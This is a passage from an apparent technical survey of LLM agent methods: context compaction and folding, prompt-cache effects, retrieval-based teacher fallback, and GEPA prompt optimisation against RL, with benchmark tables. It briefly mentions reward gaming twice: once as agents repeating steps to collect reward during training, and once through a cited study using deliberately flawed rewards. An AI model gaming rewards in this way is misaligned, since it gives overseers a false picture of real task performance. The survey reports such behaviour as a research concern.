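The study tested three open-weight models on 150 questions from each of three search benchmarks, including BrowseComp. The fixed-threshold version compacted the transcript whenever it filled 30% of the context window.

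| Model | No compaction | Fixed threshold | SelfCompact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.6% ($0.13) | 41.5% ($0.05) | 46.4% ($0.07) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 54.6% ($0.19) | 59.3% ($0.06) | 63.9% ($0.08) |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 48.9% ($0.25) | 54.7% ($0.14) | 59.2% ($0.13) |

The figures in brackets are the cost per question. SelfCompact was 4.5 to 4.9 points more accurate than the fixed threshold. The paper's abstract reports this gain "at a fraction of the token cost", but the large savings are relative to no compaction. SelfCompact cost slightly more than the fixed threshold for two of the three models.

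Without the checklist, GLM-4.7-Flash scored 41.0% when it could compact whenever it liked, about the same as with the fixed threshold. Part of SelfCompact's gain may come from compacting earlier, since it usually compacted well before the 30% mark and the search tests included no lower threshold for comparison.

*Sculptor* describes another model that needed instructions to manage its context. Li, Xu and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet tools to hide, summarise, restore and search its own context. On the key-update test, hiding outdated entries would have worked well, but 90.7% of the model's tool calls were searches and it used up its limit of 20 calls. After the researchers wrote instructions for that test, the tools raised the model's average score from 84.0% to 89.9%. On the shortest version, where there was little to clear away, they lowered it from 99.1% to 90.4%.

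It is still unclear whether an agent should compact its context when it is stuck. Under SelfCompact's checklist, a stuck agent should not compact, but Xia and colleagues found that traces of failed searching are associated with early quitting. Their trigger for stuck runs did no better than their other triggers, and neither study compared the two policies directly.

### Folding learned through reinforcement learning

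*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu et al., 2025) describes an agent trained to manage its context with two extra tools. "Branch" starts a sub-task, such as checking one candidate answer, and "return" ends it with a short message. The harness then removes every step in the branch and keeps only the message. In one search, this reduced 107,000 tokens to 6,000 over four branches. Any detail that the message omits is lost to the rest of the run.

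The reward is 1 for solving the task and 0 otherwise, with three penalties added:

- Tokens in the main thread lose 1 point if that thread fills more than half of the working context, except in turns that start a branch.
- Tokens in a branch lose 0.2 if a judge model, GPT-5-nano, finds that the agent strayed from the sub-task.
- Tokens in a failed tool call lose 1.

The researchers trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model from ByteDance, for 50 steps and compared it with agents that kept their whole history or summarised it when the context was full. The summarising and folding agents had a working context of about 32,000 tokens and could use it up to ten times.

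| Agent | BrowseComp-Plus before RL (%) | After RL (%) | SWE-bench Verified before RL (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything, 32,000 tokens | 28.6 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 48.0 |
| Keeps everything, 327,000 tokens | 47.8 | 54.0 | 55.2 | 57.4 |
| Summarises, 32,000 tokens | 38.6 | 52.7 | 48.8 | 55.0 |
| Folds, 32,000 tokens | 42.0 | 62.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |

Before training, folding scored about six points lower than a large window on both benchmarks. After training, it scored eight points higher on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified, where it solved three more of the 500 tasks. The BrowseComp-Plus test had only 150 questions, so even the eight-point lead could be due to chance.

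Much of the gain on BrowseComp-Plus had little to do with folding. RL improved the folding agent by 20 points, but it also added 16 points for the agent with a 32,000-token context window and no way to manage it. The training questions came from BrowseComp-Plus too, so all the agents could learn to search that collection.

The penalties changed how the agent used its context. Under ordinary GRPO, the folding agent's main thread on BrowseComp-Plus grew from about 12,200 tokens to 22,300, and the agent finished fewer tasks within its limits. With the penalties, the main thread shrank to 7,800 tokens, and the share of tasks the agent finished rose from 81% to 94%. Its ability to use branches also carried over to longer tasks. When the researchers combined 50 easy questions into one request, the agent used 32.6 branches on average, although it had never used more than ten in training.

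Training a model on its own summaries is difficult (Shao, Miao and colleagues, *FoldAct*, 2025). A summary determines what the model reads next, so each update to the weights also changes the situations the model will face. A poor summary can lower the reward, and the resulting update can make the next summaries worse. Summaries also get little of the training signal because they make up a small share of the text. If they account for 10% of the tokens, they get about 10% of the signal.

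FoldAct trains on summaries and actions separately and penalises the model for acting differently after reading a summary than it would after reading the full history. This penalty raised a 7B model's exact-match score on HotpotQA from 26.7% to 29.5%, but made no difference on another question set, PopQA. With few-shot prompting, the same base model scored 18.8% on HotpotQA. On a score that gives credit for partly correct answers, the gap between FoldAct and few-shot prompting was only 1.9 points.

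The problem is not solved. *SuffiCE* (2026) calls methods that train acting and summarising together "immature", with a difficult cold start and poor generalisation. *RECAP* (2026) proposes scoring each compaction directly, because a compaction's effect depends on many later actions, which makes task success a weak signal of whether the summary was good.

Stronger models can fold without this training. Xia and colleagues applied Sun, Lu and colleagues' branching scheme to frozen models. On BrowseComp it raised Qwen3.5 from 35.0% to 54.0% and GLM-5.0 from 44.6% to 60.0%, larger gains than either model got from compaction. GLM-4.7 rose from 33.8% to 44.0%, but it reached 49.0% with compaction at a fixed threshold. Xia and colleagues conclude that folding suits models with strong agentic ability. But Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 scored less than three points apart without any context management, so that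 ability is hard to judge from a benchmark score.

### Rewriting history and the prompt cache

Shortening the transcript can raise the bill, because an edit near the start invalidates the cached text that follows it.

Su, Tian and colleagues tested agents on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a context of 16,000 tokens. An agent that kept its whole transcript read 84% of its input from the cache. An agent that hid each tool result after a certain number of steps read 23% from the cache, because it edited a later part of the transcript at every step. The lost caching added 5.1 cents per task, or 31% of the cost. Hiding tool results also didn't keep the transcript within the limit, because the agent's thoughts and commands continued to accumulate.

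ReFold requires no training and no extra model calls. The harness keeps the complete transcript and sends the model a shortened copy. If a tool returns text that the model has already seen, the copy contains a pointer to the earlier step instead of repeating it. The model begins each reply with a one-line progress note and a list of recent steps it no longer needs, and the harness replaces those steps with their notes. A "restore" command adds the original text to the end of the transcript, which leaves the cached part unchanged.

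ReFold rewrites the copy once every three steps. This kept 87% of the input in the cache, compared with 51% when it rewrote the copy at every step. Compaction removed about as much of the tool output, but the agent could not recover roughly a third of all tool output, whereas with ReFold it could recover everything.

The researchers also gave Qwen3.6-27B smaller and smaller contexts on the same benchmark, using ordinary compaction with and without ReFold:

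| Usable context (tokens) | Solved out of 50, compaction only | Solved out of 50, with ReFold | Compactions per task, without and with ReFold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full window | 38 | 38 | None |
| 64,000 | 37 | 39 | 0.1 and 0.1 |
| 32,000 | 37 | 35 | 1.0 and 0.1 |
| 24,000 | 37 | 40 | 2.3 and 0.4 |
| 16,000 | 38 | 37 | 5.0 and 3.3 |

Even with five compactions per task, the agent solved as many tasks as it did with the full window. With only 50 tasks, the test could easily have missed a small loss, but it would have shown one as large as *CompAct-Bench* suggests. Coding agents may lose less from compaction than search agents because their edits stay in the files and they can rerun the tests, while a search agent's findings may exist only in its transcript. ReFold mainly improved efficiency, using 18% to 60% fewer tokens across five benchmarks and two models with no clear change in the number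 of tasks solved.

SelfCompact and Context-Folding also preserve the cache. SelfCompact adds its checklist at the end of the transcript, so a decision to continue without compacting costs very little. A compaction recovers its cost on the next call if the transcript was more than ten times as long as the summary, and in the search runs it was 20 to 80 times as long. Context-Folding returns to the point where the branch began, and everything before that point is still in the cache.

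### When summarisation fails

Yang and colleagues found that long runs depend heavily on the harness. In one of T1's training campaigns, the harness requested summaries whose length did not match the context budget, and 98.3% of full-summary attempts failed. This can happen if, for example, a harness waits until 2,000 tokens are left and then requests a 4,000-token summary. When a summary failed, the harness kept only a short fragment of the history. They report that the agents then repeated work they had already done, average turns rose from 22 to 30, and more runs hit the time limit.

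Training continued to run normally, producing trajectories and rewards. A rise in turns can also mean an agent has learned to be more thorough, as with the finished T1, or is repeating steps to collect reward. Yang and colleagues therefore advise checking what information the agent still has after each compaction before changing the reward. Penalizing long runs would not have restored the missing history.

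This happened during training, so it does not directly test a good agent in a faulty harness. But the finished model would depend on its summaries in the same way. An agent that has learned to recover from errors can't do so if the harness deletes the record of them.

### What training changes

Training doesn't remove the context limit. Agents reach it slightly later after SFT because they no longer need exemplars, which saves the space of seven turns out of 84 in the earlier example. RL can make agents more likely to reach the limit, because it often teaches them to work for longer, as it did with T1. Folding agents also made more tool calls after RL on both benchmarks.

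RL can teach a model to manage a limited context. In 2025, this made a 36B model with a 32,000-token context perform at least as well as the same model with a context ten times as long. In 2026, GLM-5.0 and Qwen3.5 gained 15 to 19 points from a similar branching scheme with no further training. For models that strong, it is cheaper to try changing the harness first. Training makes more sense for a small model that can't follow such a scheme from instructions, though the model still needs a harness that saves the summaries correctly.

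## Retrieving demonstrations at each step instead of training

ReAct's prompt contained the same few exemplars at every step of a run, whether or not they were relevant to it. A harness can instead keep a library of recorded runs and show the model only the passages that resemble its current situation. This gives the model a teacher's experience without a training run, which would take time and have to be repeated when the agent's design changes.

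In *Inference-Time Distillation*, Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025) combine this kind of retrieval with a fallback from a student model to a more expensive teacher. The teacher is Claude Sonnet 4.5, at $3.00 per million input tokens, and the student is GPT-4.1-mini, at $0.40. The teacher first works through a few hundred tasks. The harness stores each run with an embedding of its goal, its plan and each step's reasoning. An embedding is a list of numbers that lets a program measure how similar two texts are in meaning.

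### One step

Suppose that the agent is playing ALFWorld and has to put a candle in a drawer. The harness first finds the stored tasks with the most similar goals and shows the student the teacher's plans for them, and the student writes a plan of its own. Later the student finds a candle on a shelf. The next step goes as follows:

1. The harness compares the student's goal, plan and current situation with the stored steps and averages the similarities.
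2. It puts the six closest matches into the student's prompt, each with a few neighbouring steps. One of them might show the teacher picking up a bar of soap and carrying it to a cabinet.
3. The student writes three candidate answers, each with a line of reasoning and an action.
4. If all three actions are "take candle 1 from shelf 1", the harness runs that action.
5. If the actions differ, the harness asks the teacher for this step. The student takes over again at the next one.

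A cascade is a system that tries a cheap model first and an expensive one second. This method is a self-consistency cascade, because agreement among the student's samples determines whether the student or the teacher acts. Disagreement doesn't always mean that the student is wrong. If the samples name three different drawers and any of them would work, calling the teacher adds unnecessary cost.

In AppWorld, differently worded scripts can do the same thing, so another call to GPT-4.1-mini judges whether the three are equivalent.

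Based on the published token counts, the student reads about 5,100 tokens per step on ALFWorld, and each step costs $0.0023 with all three samples included. The teacher working alone reads about 1,400 tokens per step, and each step costs $0.0049. The student's input is 7.5 times cheaper per token, but its prompt is nearly four times as long, so its steps cost a little under half as much as the teacher's.

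### Results on ALFWorld and AppWorld

The library held 500 teacher runs for ALFWorld and 147 for AppWorld. Sarukkai and colleagues then tested the agents on 134 games and 168 tasks:

| Agent | ALFWorld success (%) | Cost per game | AppWorld success (%) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 18 | $0.018 | 28 | $0.05 |
| Student with teacher fallback, no examples | 63 | $0.025 | 41 | $0.18 |
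| Student with retrieved examples | 87 | $0.026 | 55 | $0.09 |
| Student with examples and fallback | 96 | $0.024 | 66 | $0.17 |
| Teacher alone | 89 | $0.059 | 83 | $0.59 |

On ALFWorld, most of the gain came from the examples. The examples also shortened the average game from 27 steps to 12, so the cost per game rose by only about 40% even though each prompt was more than three times as long. The fallback added nine points, and the teacher took only 3.9% of the steps.

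The full system beat its own teacher, but the teacher had no examples. When given the same retrieved examples, the teacher won 94% of games. An appendix gives the full system's score as 94% instead of 96%, a difference of about three games.

On AppWorld, which was harder, the full system reached 79% of the teacher's success rate and cost 3.5 times less, with the teacher taking 22% of the steps. It nearly matched the teacher on the easiest tasks (91% against 96%) but fell far behind on the hardest (43% against 71%).

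Using disagreement to choose which steps to send to the teacher worked better than choosing them at random. Without examples in the prompt, the student solved 41% of AppWorld tasks when disagreement sent 21% of its steps to the teacher, and 33% when the harness sent a random 20%. The comparison wasn't run with examples in the prompt, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 55% to 66% came from choosing the right steps.

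The results followed the same order with Llama-3.3-70B as the student. On ALFWorld it scored 50% without examples or the fallback, 87% with examples, and 93% with both. On AppWorld it scored 11%, 32% and 44%. GPT-4.1-mini with examples still won 84% of games when the library held 100 games instead of 500.

When the harness retrieved whole runs once, at the start, instead of new examples at every step, the student's accuracy was the same on ALFWorld and one point lower on AppWorld. The cost was 26% higher on ALFWorld and 60% higher on AppWorld because whole runs are longer than fragments. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, also compared the two schedules, using small frozen models. Refreshing the examples usually helped when the library matched the task, but in one setting with four examples it lowered success on ALFWorld's harder task types from 65%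 to 56%. They suspect that the model loses track when its past actions stay in the prompt but the examples that guided them are removed.

### When the library pays for itself

The 500 ALFWorld demonstrations cost $29.50, and the full system saves $0.035 per game compared with the teacher, so it breaks even after about 843 games, as Sarukkai and colleagues report. For AppWorld, the demonstrations cost $86.73 and the system saves $0.42 per task, so it breaks even after about 207 tasks. If the owner wanted the demonstration tasks done anyway, the library costs almost nothing extra and the saving starts with the next task.

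These estimates leave out prompt caching, and including it could change which system is cheaper. The harness puts the retrieved examples in the system prompt, ahead of the transcript, so new examples at each step invalidate the student's cached transcript. The teacher working alone keeps its cache. On AppWorld, the teacher alone processes about 185,000 tokens over 20 steps, most of them repeated. If its prompt grows steadily and repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price, its cost falls from $0.59 per task to roughly $0.14, less than the full system's $0.17.

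This estimate is rough, and caching would also save the full system something, mainly on calls to the teacher. But the 3.5-fold saving probably shrinks a lot. Retrieving once at the start might then be cheaper than retrieving at every step, because the examples would stay in the cache. Placing fresh examples after the transcript would also preserve most of the cache.

### Compared with a fine-tuned student

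Sarukkai and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on ALFWorld, where it won 94% of games, seven percentage points more than the same model with retrieved examples and about the same as the full system. They don't give the fine-tuned model's cost per game, so the comparison covers accuracy only.

Ferraz and colleagues found a similar gap with Qwen 2.5-7B on ALFWorld's standard test games. The frozen model won 83.6% of them with retrieved runs, and the fine-tuned one won 94.1%.

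On AppWorld, Sarukkai and colleagues could not get fine-tuning to work. The commercial services failed on their training data, and Llama-3.3-70B solved no tasks at all, although its training loss had converged. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning agents is difficult. A score of exactly zero suggests a fault in the set-up, though, and other groups have since trained much smaller models on this benchmark. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, report results on the same 168 test tasks:

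| Agent | AppWorld success (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini alone | 28 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with examples and teacher fallback | 66 |
| Qwen3-14B alone | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-14B after SFT on synthetic trajectories | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-14B after RL | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 83.9 |

The two students start from similar scores, and both kinds of training raised Qwen3-14B's score more than retrieval and fallback raised GPT-4.1-mini's. The comparison is loose because the harnesses and step limits differ. The 86.9% also comes from a single leaderboard run, and the same model averaged 83.2% over four runs.

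The trained model needs no teacher while it works, but training it took far more runs than building the retrieval library. Pu and colleagues ran 32 attempts at each of 90 tasks in every round for 90 rounds, or about 259,000 runs, while the library took 147 runs and cost $87. GRPO needs at least one success per group. If the model solves a task 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 34% in a group of 8 attempts and 81% in a group of 32.

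### Why the examples have to be close

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested what makes exemplars work in ALFWorld. The game has six task types, such as heating an object or putting two objects somewhere, and ReAct's two exemplars always matched the type of the current game. Verma and colleagues changed the exemplars and left everything else alone:

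| Exemplars in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) | GPT-3.5 Instruct (%) | GPT-4 (%) | Claude 3 Opus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the same task type | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| One from another type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
| Both from another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |
| Same type, but objects renamed with synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50.0 |

Success rates collapsed for all four models when both exemplars came from another task type, although up to 80% of the actions are the same across types. Even with exemplars of a very similar task, putting one object somewhere, GPT-3.5 Instruct succeeded at putting two objects there only 9% of the time, compared with 52% in the original set-up. Renaming objects, such as calling a cabinet a cupboard or a microwave an oven, drastically lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score but hardly affected GPT-3.5 Instruct's.

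The thoughts in the exemplars mattered less. Verma and colleagues replaced them with a stock phrase containing no information about the task, and the GPT models did about as well as before, though Claude 3 Opus fell from 56.6% to 30%. They conclude that the models copied similar solutions from the prompt instead of reasoning about the task, and object that this forces people to write exemplars for every kind of problem.

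Retrieval removes that burden because the harness finds the similar example automatically. ALFWorld has only six task types, so its library of 500 stored games almost always contains a near-copy of the current one. This probably explains why the student's score rose more steeply there than on AppWorld, where the tasks are more varied and the library is smaller.

Verma and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, and ran GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on only 60 games each. Strong models now depend much less on examples, and Sonnet 4.5 wins 89% of games without any. But GPT-4.1-mini wins only 18% without them, and this method is meant for inexpensive student models like it.

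### Tasks unlike any stored one

Sarukkai and colleagues looked at 53 AppWorld tasks that the teacher solved but the student, given retrieved examples, did not. A judge model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, linked 48 of the failures to the examples. In 33 of these, it found that the examples lacked something the student needed, such as how to call a particular function or handle an error. One task was to remove songs from a Spotify queue. One of the three retrieved examples showed how to read the queue, but none showed how to delete from it. The teacher had deleted the songs from back to front, so the positions of the remaining ones did not change.

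The count may be too high, since the researchers asked the judge what the examples "fail to teach", and almost any failure fits that description. Still, it agrees with a more controlled test by Ferraz and colleagues. They gave the frozen model Ministral 3-8B a library of expert runs and tested it on ALFWorld's harder task types. The model won 44% of games when the library covered those types and 9% when it covered only the easier ones. Qwen 2.5-7B dropped less, from 69% to 54%.

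Fine-tuned models have trouble with new task types too. Ferraz and colleagues trained on the easier types and tested on both groups, with a library that included the harder ones:

| Ministral 3-8B on ALFWorld | Types seen in training (%) | New types (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, with retrieved runs | 54.8 | 47.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 98.6 | 34.4 |
| Fine-tuned, with retrieved runs added at test time | 97.3 | 67.2 |
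| Fine-tuned with retrieved runs in its training prompts | 97.3 | 88.5 |

The last model had learned to use retrieved runs, and could do so even on task types it had never trained on. With five stored runs per new type, it won 84% of games in a repeat of the test, compared with 92% with the full library. With no library, it won 31%, no more than the model with ordinary fine-tuning. A builder who can afford to fine-tune can therefore combine training with retrieval, and can add a new kind of task by recording a few runs of it.

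The ALFWorld games in *Inference-Time Distillation* don't test retrieval on new types of task. The benchmark labels them out-of-distribution, but they come from the same six task types as the stored runs. For a new type of task, a harness could use the similarity scores it already computes and send a step to the teacher when the closest match is poor.

### Errors on which every sample agrees

The fallback works only if the student's samples disagree when the student is wrong. All three samples come from the same model with the same retrieved examples, so a misleading example can lead to the same mistake in all three. Sarukkai and colleagues also ran their models at a temperature of 0.1 unless they noted otherwise. Temperature controls how much a model's answers vary, and at 0.1 they vary little, so the samples agree easily. On AppWorld, the student model itself judges whether the three scripts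 are equivalent.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often a model's answers are wrong even when most of them match, using exam questions instead of agent tasks. GPT-4.1-mini answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. When at least 40 of the 50 answers matched, the majority answer was wrong 36% to 43% of the time with plain prompts. For the larger GPT-4.1, the figure was 48%. Most agent steps are easier than these questions, so the rate should be lower in a household game, but a larger student is not necessarily safer.

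*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in every sample. These errors did not become rarer as models grew, although other errors did. A detector based on agreement between samples did about as well as chance at distinguishing them from correct answers.

Even a low rate of such errors can make many tasks fail. The full system takes about 12 steps on an AppWorld task. If the student made an unnoticed, unrepaired error on 3.4% of steps, it would finish $0.966^{12}$, or 66%, of its tasks, which is its actual score. Some of its failures must have had other causes, so the true error rate is probably lower.

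One remedy is to sample different models. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, compared voting among several models with voting among repeated samples from one model. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the mixed vote chose the right answer for 17 and the single-model vote for 11. On graduate-level science questions, the mixed vote was only 2.6 points better, which could be chance. The gain was smaller there because the models were more likely to share a misconception.

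In an agent, three different models would probably also disagree more often about harmless choices, such as which drawer to open first, and each disagreement requires a teacher call. The extra calls are easiest to justify before actions that the agent can't undo.

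## Automatic prompt rewriting compared with reinforcement learning

Retrieval gives an agent past experience as examples. A builder can also turn that experience into instructions by having a model read failed runs and rewrite the agent's prompt. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe one such method in *GEPA* (short for Genetic-Pareto) and report that it beat RL by an average of six points on six tasks with up to 35 times fewer runs. Later studies that trained for longer with RL found that RL beat GEPA on other tasks, and GEPA has improved results only slightly on long tool-using runs.

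### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

GEPA starts with a simple prompt, a training set and a validation set. It then repeats these steps until it has used up its budget of runs:

1. The program picks a prompt from its pool of candidates and runs the system with it on three training tasks.
2. A language model reads the prompt, the trajectories, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message. It diagnoses the failures in words and writes a new version of the prompt. If the system uses several prompts, GEPA rewrites one at a time, in rotation.
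3. The system attempts the same three tasks with the new version. If the average score does not rise, GEPA discards it.
4. Otherwise, GEPA scores the new version on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.

GEPA returns the candidate prompt with the best average validation score, but during the search it also rewrites prompts with worse averages. Suppose that prompt A solves validation tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only 2 and 3, and prompt C solves only 4. GEPA drops B because A does at least as well on every task, but keeps C because no other prompt solves task 4. It picks A three times out of four and C one time out of four, in proportion to the number of tasks on which each is best. On four of the benchmarks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the current best prompt.

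GEPA can also merge two candidates that descend from the same prompt but improve different parts of the system. Merging helped GPT-4.1 mini slightly and hurt Qwen3-8B. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that merging could help both models with the right settings, but that features of the prompts did not predict which merges would work.

GEPA rewrote the prompts of a fixed program for HotpotQA that searches Wikipedia, summarises what it finds and searches again. The original instruction for the second search was one line, which told the model to produce a query from the question and the first summary. GEPA's version for GPT-4.1 mini runs to about a page. It explains that the first search often covers only one of the things the question mentions, and tells the model to look for the missing document instead of paraphrasing the question. In its example, the summary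 has the population of a small parish but the question asks about the wider region, so the model should search for "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". This instruction addresses bad queries, which were the main cause of search failures in Jacovi and colleagues' study. With all its prompts rewritten, the program's score on HotpotQA rose from 38% to 69%.

### GEPA against GRPO

The comparison with RL used Qwen3-8B. GRPO had 24,000 runs per task, which is 500 training steps with 12 attempts at each of four questions. Besides HotpotQA, the tasks were:

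- HoVer, which requires finding the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim.
- PUPA, in which the system gets help from an outside model without revealing the user's private details.
- IFBench, which tests whether answers obey precise constraints, such as using a word three times.
- AIME 2025 and LiveBench-Math, two sets of maths problems.

| Task | Untrained (%) | GRPO (%) | GEPA (%) | Runs used by GEPA |
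|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

The "up to 20%" in the paper's abstract refers to HotpotQA, where prompt rewriting beat GRPO by 19 points. GRPO won by six points on AIME, although that test has only 30 questions, each attempted five times. The two methods effectively tied on LiveBench-Math, where the 0.7-point gap is about one question.

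The figure of 35 times fewer runs comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. IFBench is a poor example of efficient learning because GRPO ended below the untrained model and GEPA gained only 1.7 points, which could be chance on 294 test questions. Counting each method's whole budget, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer runs than GRPO. Most of GEPA's runs were used to score candidate prompts, so a smaller validation set would reduce its runs further.

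### Why words can teach more per run

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per run. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which is 1 when $p$ is 0.5, about 0.29 when $p$ is 0.05, and 0 when the model always fails. A trajectory with an error message can show which step failed and why, even if every attempt fails. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, tested this on a puzzle that the untrained model almost never solved, finding a path between two points in a network. RL alone earned almost no reward for about 250 training steps. When GEPA also rewrote the prompt during training, using feedback on where each path went wrong, reward began to appear around step 50.

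GEPA also had more information than GRPO in the original comparison. On HotpotQA, its written feedback listed the relevant documents the system had not yet found at each stage, while GRPO received only a final score. A separate reward for each document found would have given GRPO some of the same information, so the 19-point gap does not isolate the benefit of giving feedback in words.

### What a better prompt can't do

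Instructions can only draw on skills a model already has. This may be why GRPO beat GEPA on AIME, where the model mostly needs to be better at maths. Tiwari and colleagues found a clearer case when they trained a model's weights and prompts together on maths problems. The new weights raised its score from 20.0% to 47.2%, and the new prompts added almost nothing. However, the model was weak at following instructions to begin with, which would also limit what a prompt could do.

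GEPA's prompts are much shorter than ones filled with worked examples, but they can still grow, and the model reads them at every step. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026), a terminal agent's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after one round of GEPA and 195 after a second. At 20 tokens a line, 195 lines is 3,900 tokens. An agent that takes 94 turns, as T1 did on average, would read about 367,000 tokens of instructions. If cached text is billed at a tenth of the normal price, that would cost as much as about 37,000 uncached tokens. Fine-tuning can instead shorten the prompt, as it did for FireAct.

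### Was the RL baseline strong enough?

GRPO's result on HotpotQA looks weak. After 24,000 runs, it answered only three more of the 300 test questions correctly, a gain of one point. The training set had only 150 questions, so GRPO attempted each about 160 times. Agrawal and colleagues used LoRA and tried several values of three training settings by hand. When they trained all the weights on a shorter version of HoVer, GEPA kept a similar lead. GRPO had also done far worse than PPO on HotpotQA in *Search-R1*.

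The GRPO code in the GEPA study came from Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025), *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*. They used it with similar settings on a version of HoVer that allows more searches, but with 500 training questions and 36,000 runs. GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 60.6 to 71.0, a gain of about 10 points, compared with 3 in the GEPA study. A different loss, a different way of grouping the attempts and further tuning raised it to 75.3. The GRPO baseline in the GEPA study could therefore probably have been better, although another four points on HoVer would not have closed a gap of almost 14.

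Tiwari and colleagues, who include GEPA's first author, gave RL far more runs. They trained Qwen3-8B with a method similar to GRPO on CodeIO, which asks for the output of a program, and on HoVer-hard, a difficult version of HoVer:

| Task | Untrained (%) | GEPA alone (%) | RL alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIO | 22.8 | 30.2 | 41.4 |
| HoVer-hard | 2.6 | 10.1 | 19.7 |

When the two methods were compared on CodeIO, RL had used about 282,000 runs, nearly 12 times as many as in the GEPA study. Prompt rewriting helped on both tasks, but RL's gains were more than twice as large.

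The same pattern appeared with a larger model. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) compared GEPA with RL on Qwen3-30B-A3B in three environments with deliberately flawed rewards. RL needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls, but in two of the three environments no prompt fully matched RL. Frontier models such as GPT-5.2 wrote the prompts, so weak rewriting is unlikely to explain the gap. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that a single prompt can hold only a limited amount of information, and that GEPA explores less because it makes a few large changes while RL makes many small ones.

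GEPA's advantage over RL therefore seems to depend on a small budget of runs. Rewriting the prompt will probably help more than RL at a few thousand runs, but less at a few hundred thousand.

### Gains on long tool-using runs

None of the six original tasks is a long agent run. Even on HotpotQA and HoVer, a fixed program decides how many searches to make. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GEPA on longer tasks from two benchmarks, τ³-Banking (97 customer-service tasks) and Terminal-Bench 2. They used GPT-5.4 with two harnesses and ran every task eight times. They also tested AHE, which can change more of the harness than just the prompt.

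| Benchmark and harness | Original agent (%) | After GEPA (%) | After AHE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-Banking, MiniSWE | 27.4 | 28.2 | 32.9 |
| τ³-Banking, Codex | 30.3 | 29.5 | 36.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, MiniSWE | 65.9 | 68.5 | 70.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Codex | 69.9 | 68.1 | 72.1 |

GEPA's effect ranged from −1.8 to +2.7 points, and none of the four changes is clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs. The scores include the tasks that GEPA used for its search, which should have favoured it. Each time, the agent with the new prompt solved some tasks that the original agent had never solved and failed some that the original had solved. AHE did better all four times, so on these tasks the rest of the harness may have had more room for improvement than the prompt.

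Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi ran GEPA on hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 with GPT-5.5, and success rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. When they added tasks that GEPA had not seen, the optimised agent scored 54.5% and the original 56.8%. These percentages fit two runs each of 12 tasks at first and 22 later, which would make the final gap one run out of 44. The optimised prompt is better evidence of overfitting, because it contained details that seemed to come from particular tasks. All three work for RELAI, which makes a competing optimiser that came first in the study.

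A small training set makes overfitting more likely. *MAGE* (2026) reports that GEPA overfitted 30 training examples because a cluster of similar failures pushed the prompt towards a narrow strategy. A standard chain-of-thought prompt with no optimisation scored 70.0%, higher than every method that rewrote prompts from feedback. Some of GEPA's gains elsewhere may come from starting with a one-line prompt that any careful author could have improved.

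Bai and Shi (2026), in *MAS-PromptBench*, extended GEPA to systems of several agents and tested it on nine tasks. For a single agent, the average gain was 4.2 points, including 13 on HotpotQA and 14 on APPS, a set of programming problems. For teams of four, the average ranged from −0.5 to +2.3, depending on how the agents were connected. Individual results ran from a gain of 24 points on a tool-calling test to a loss of 16 on maths. The gains also shrank as teams grew:

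| Agents in the team | Average change on HotpotQA and LiveCodeBench (points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | +2.4 |
| 4 | +0.6 |
| 8 | −0.9 |
| 10 | −2.1 |

This version of GEPA rewrites each agent's prompt separately, so an improvement to one agent can get lost when other agents process its output. The gains were larger when agents exchanged messages in a fixed format (4.3 points) than in free text (1.6 points).

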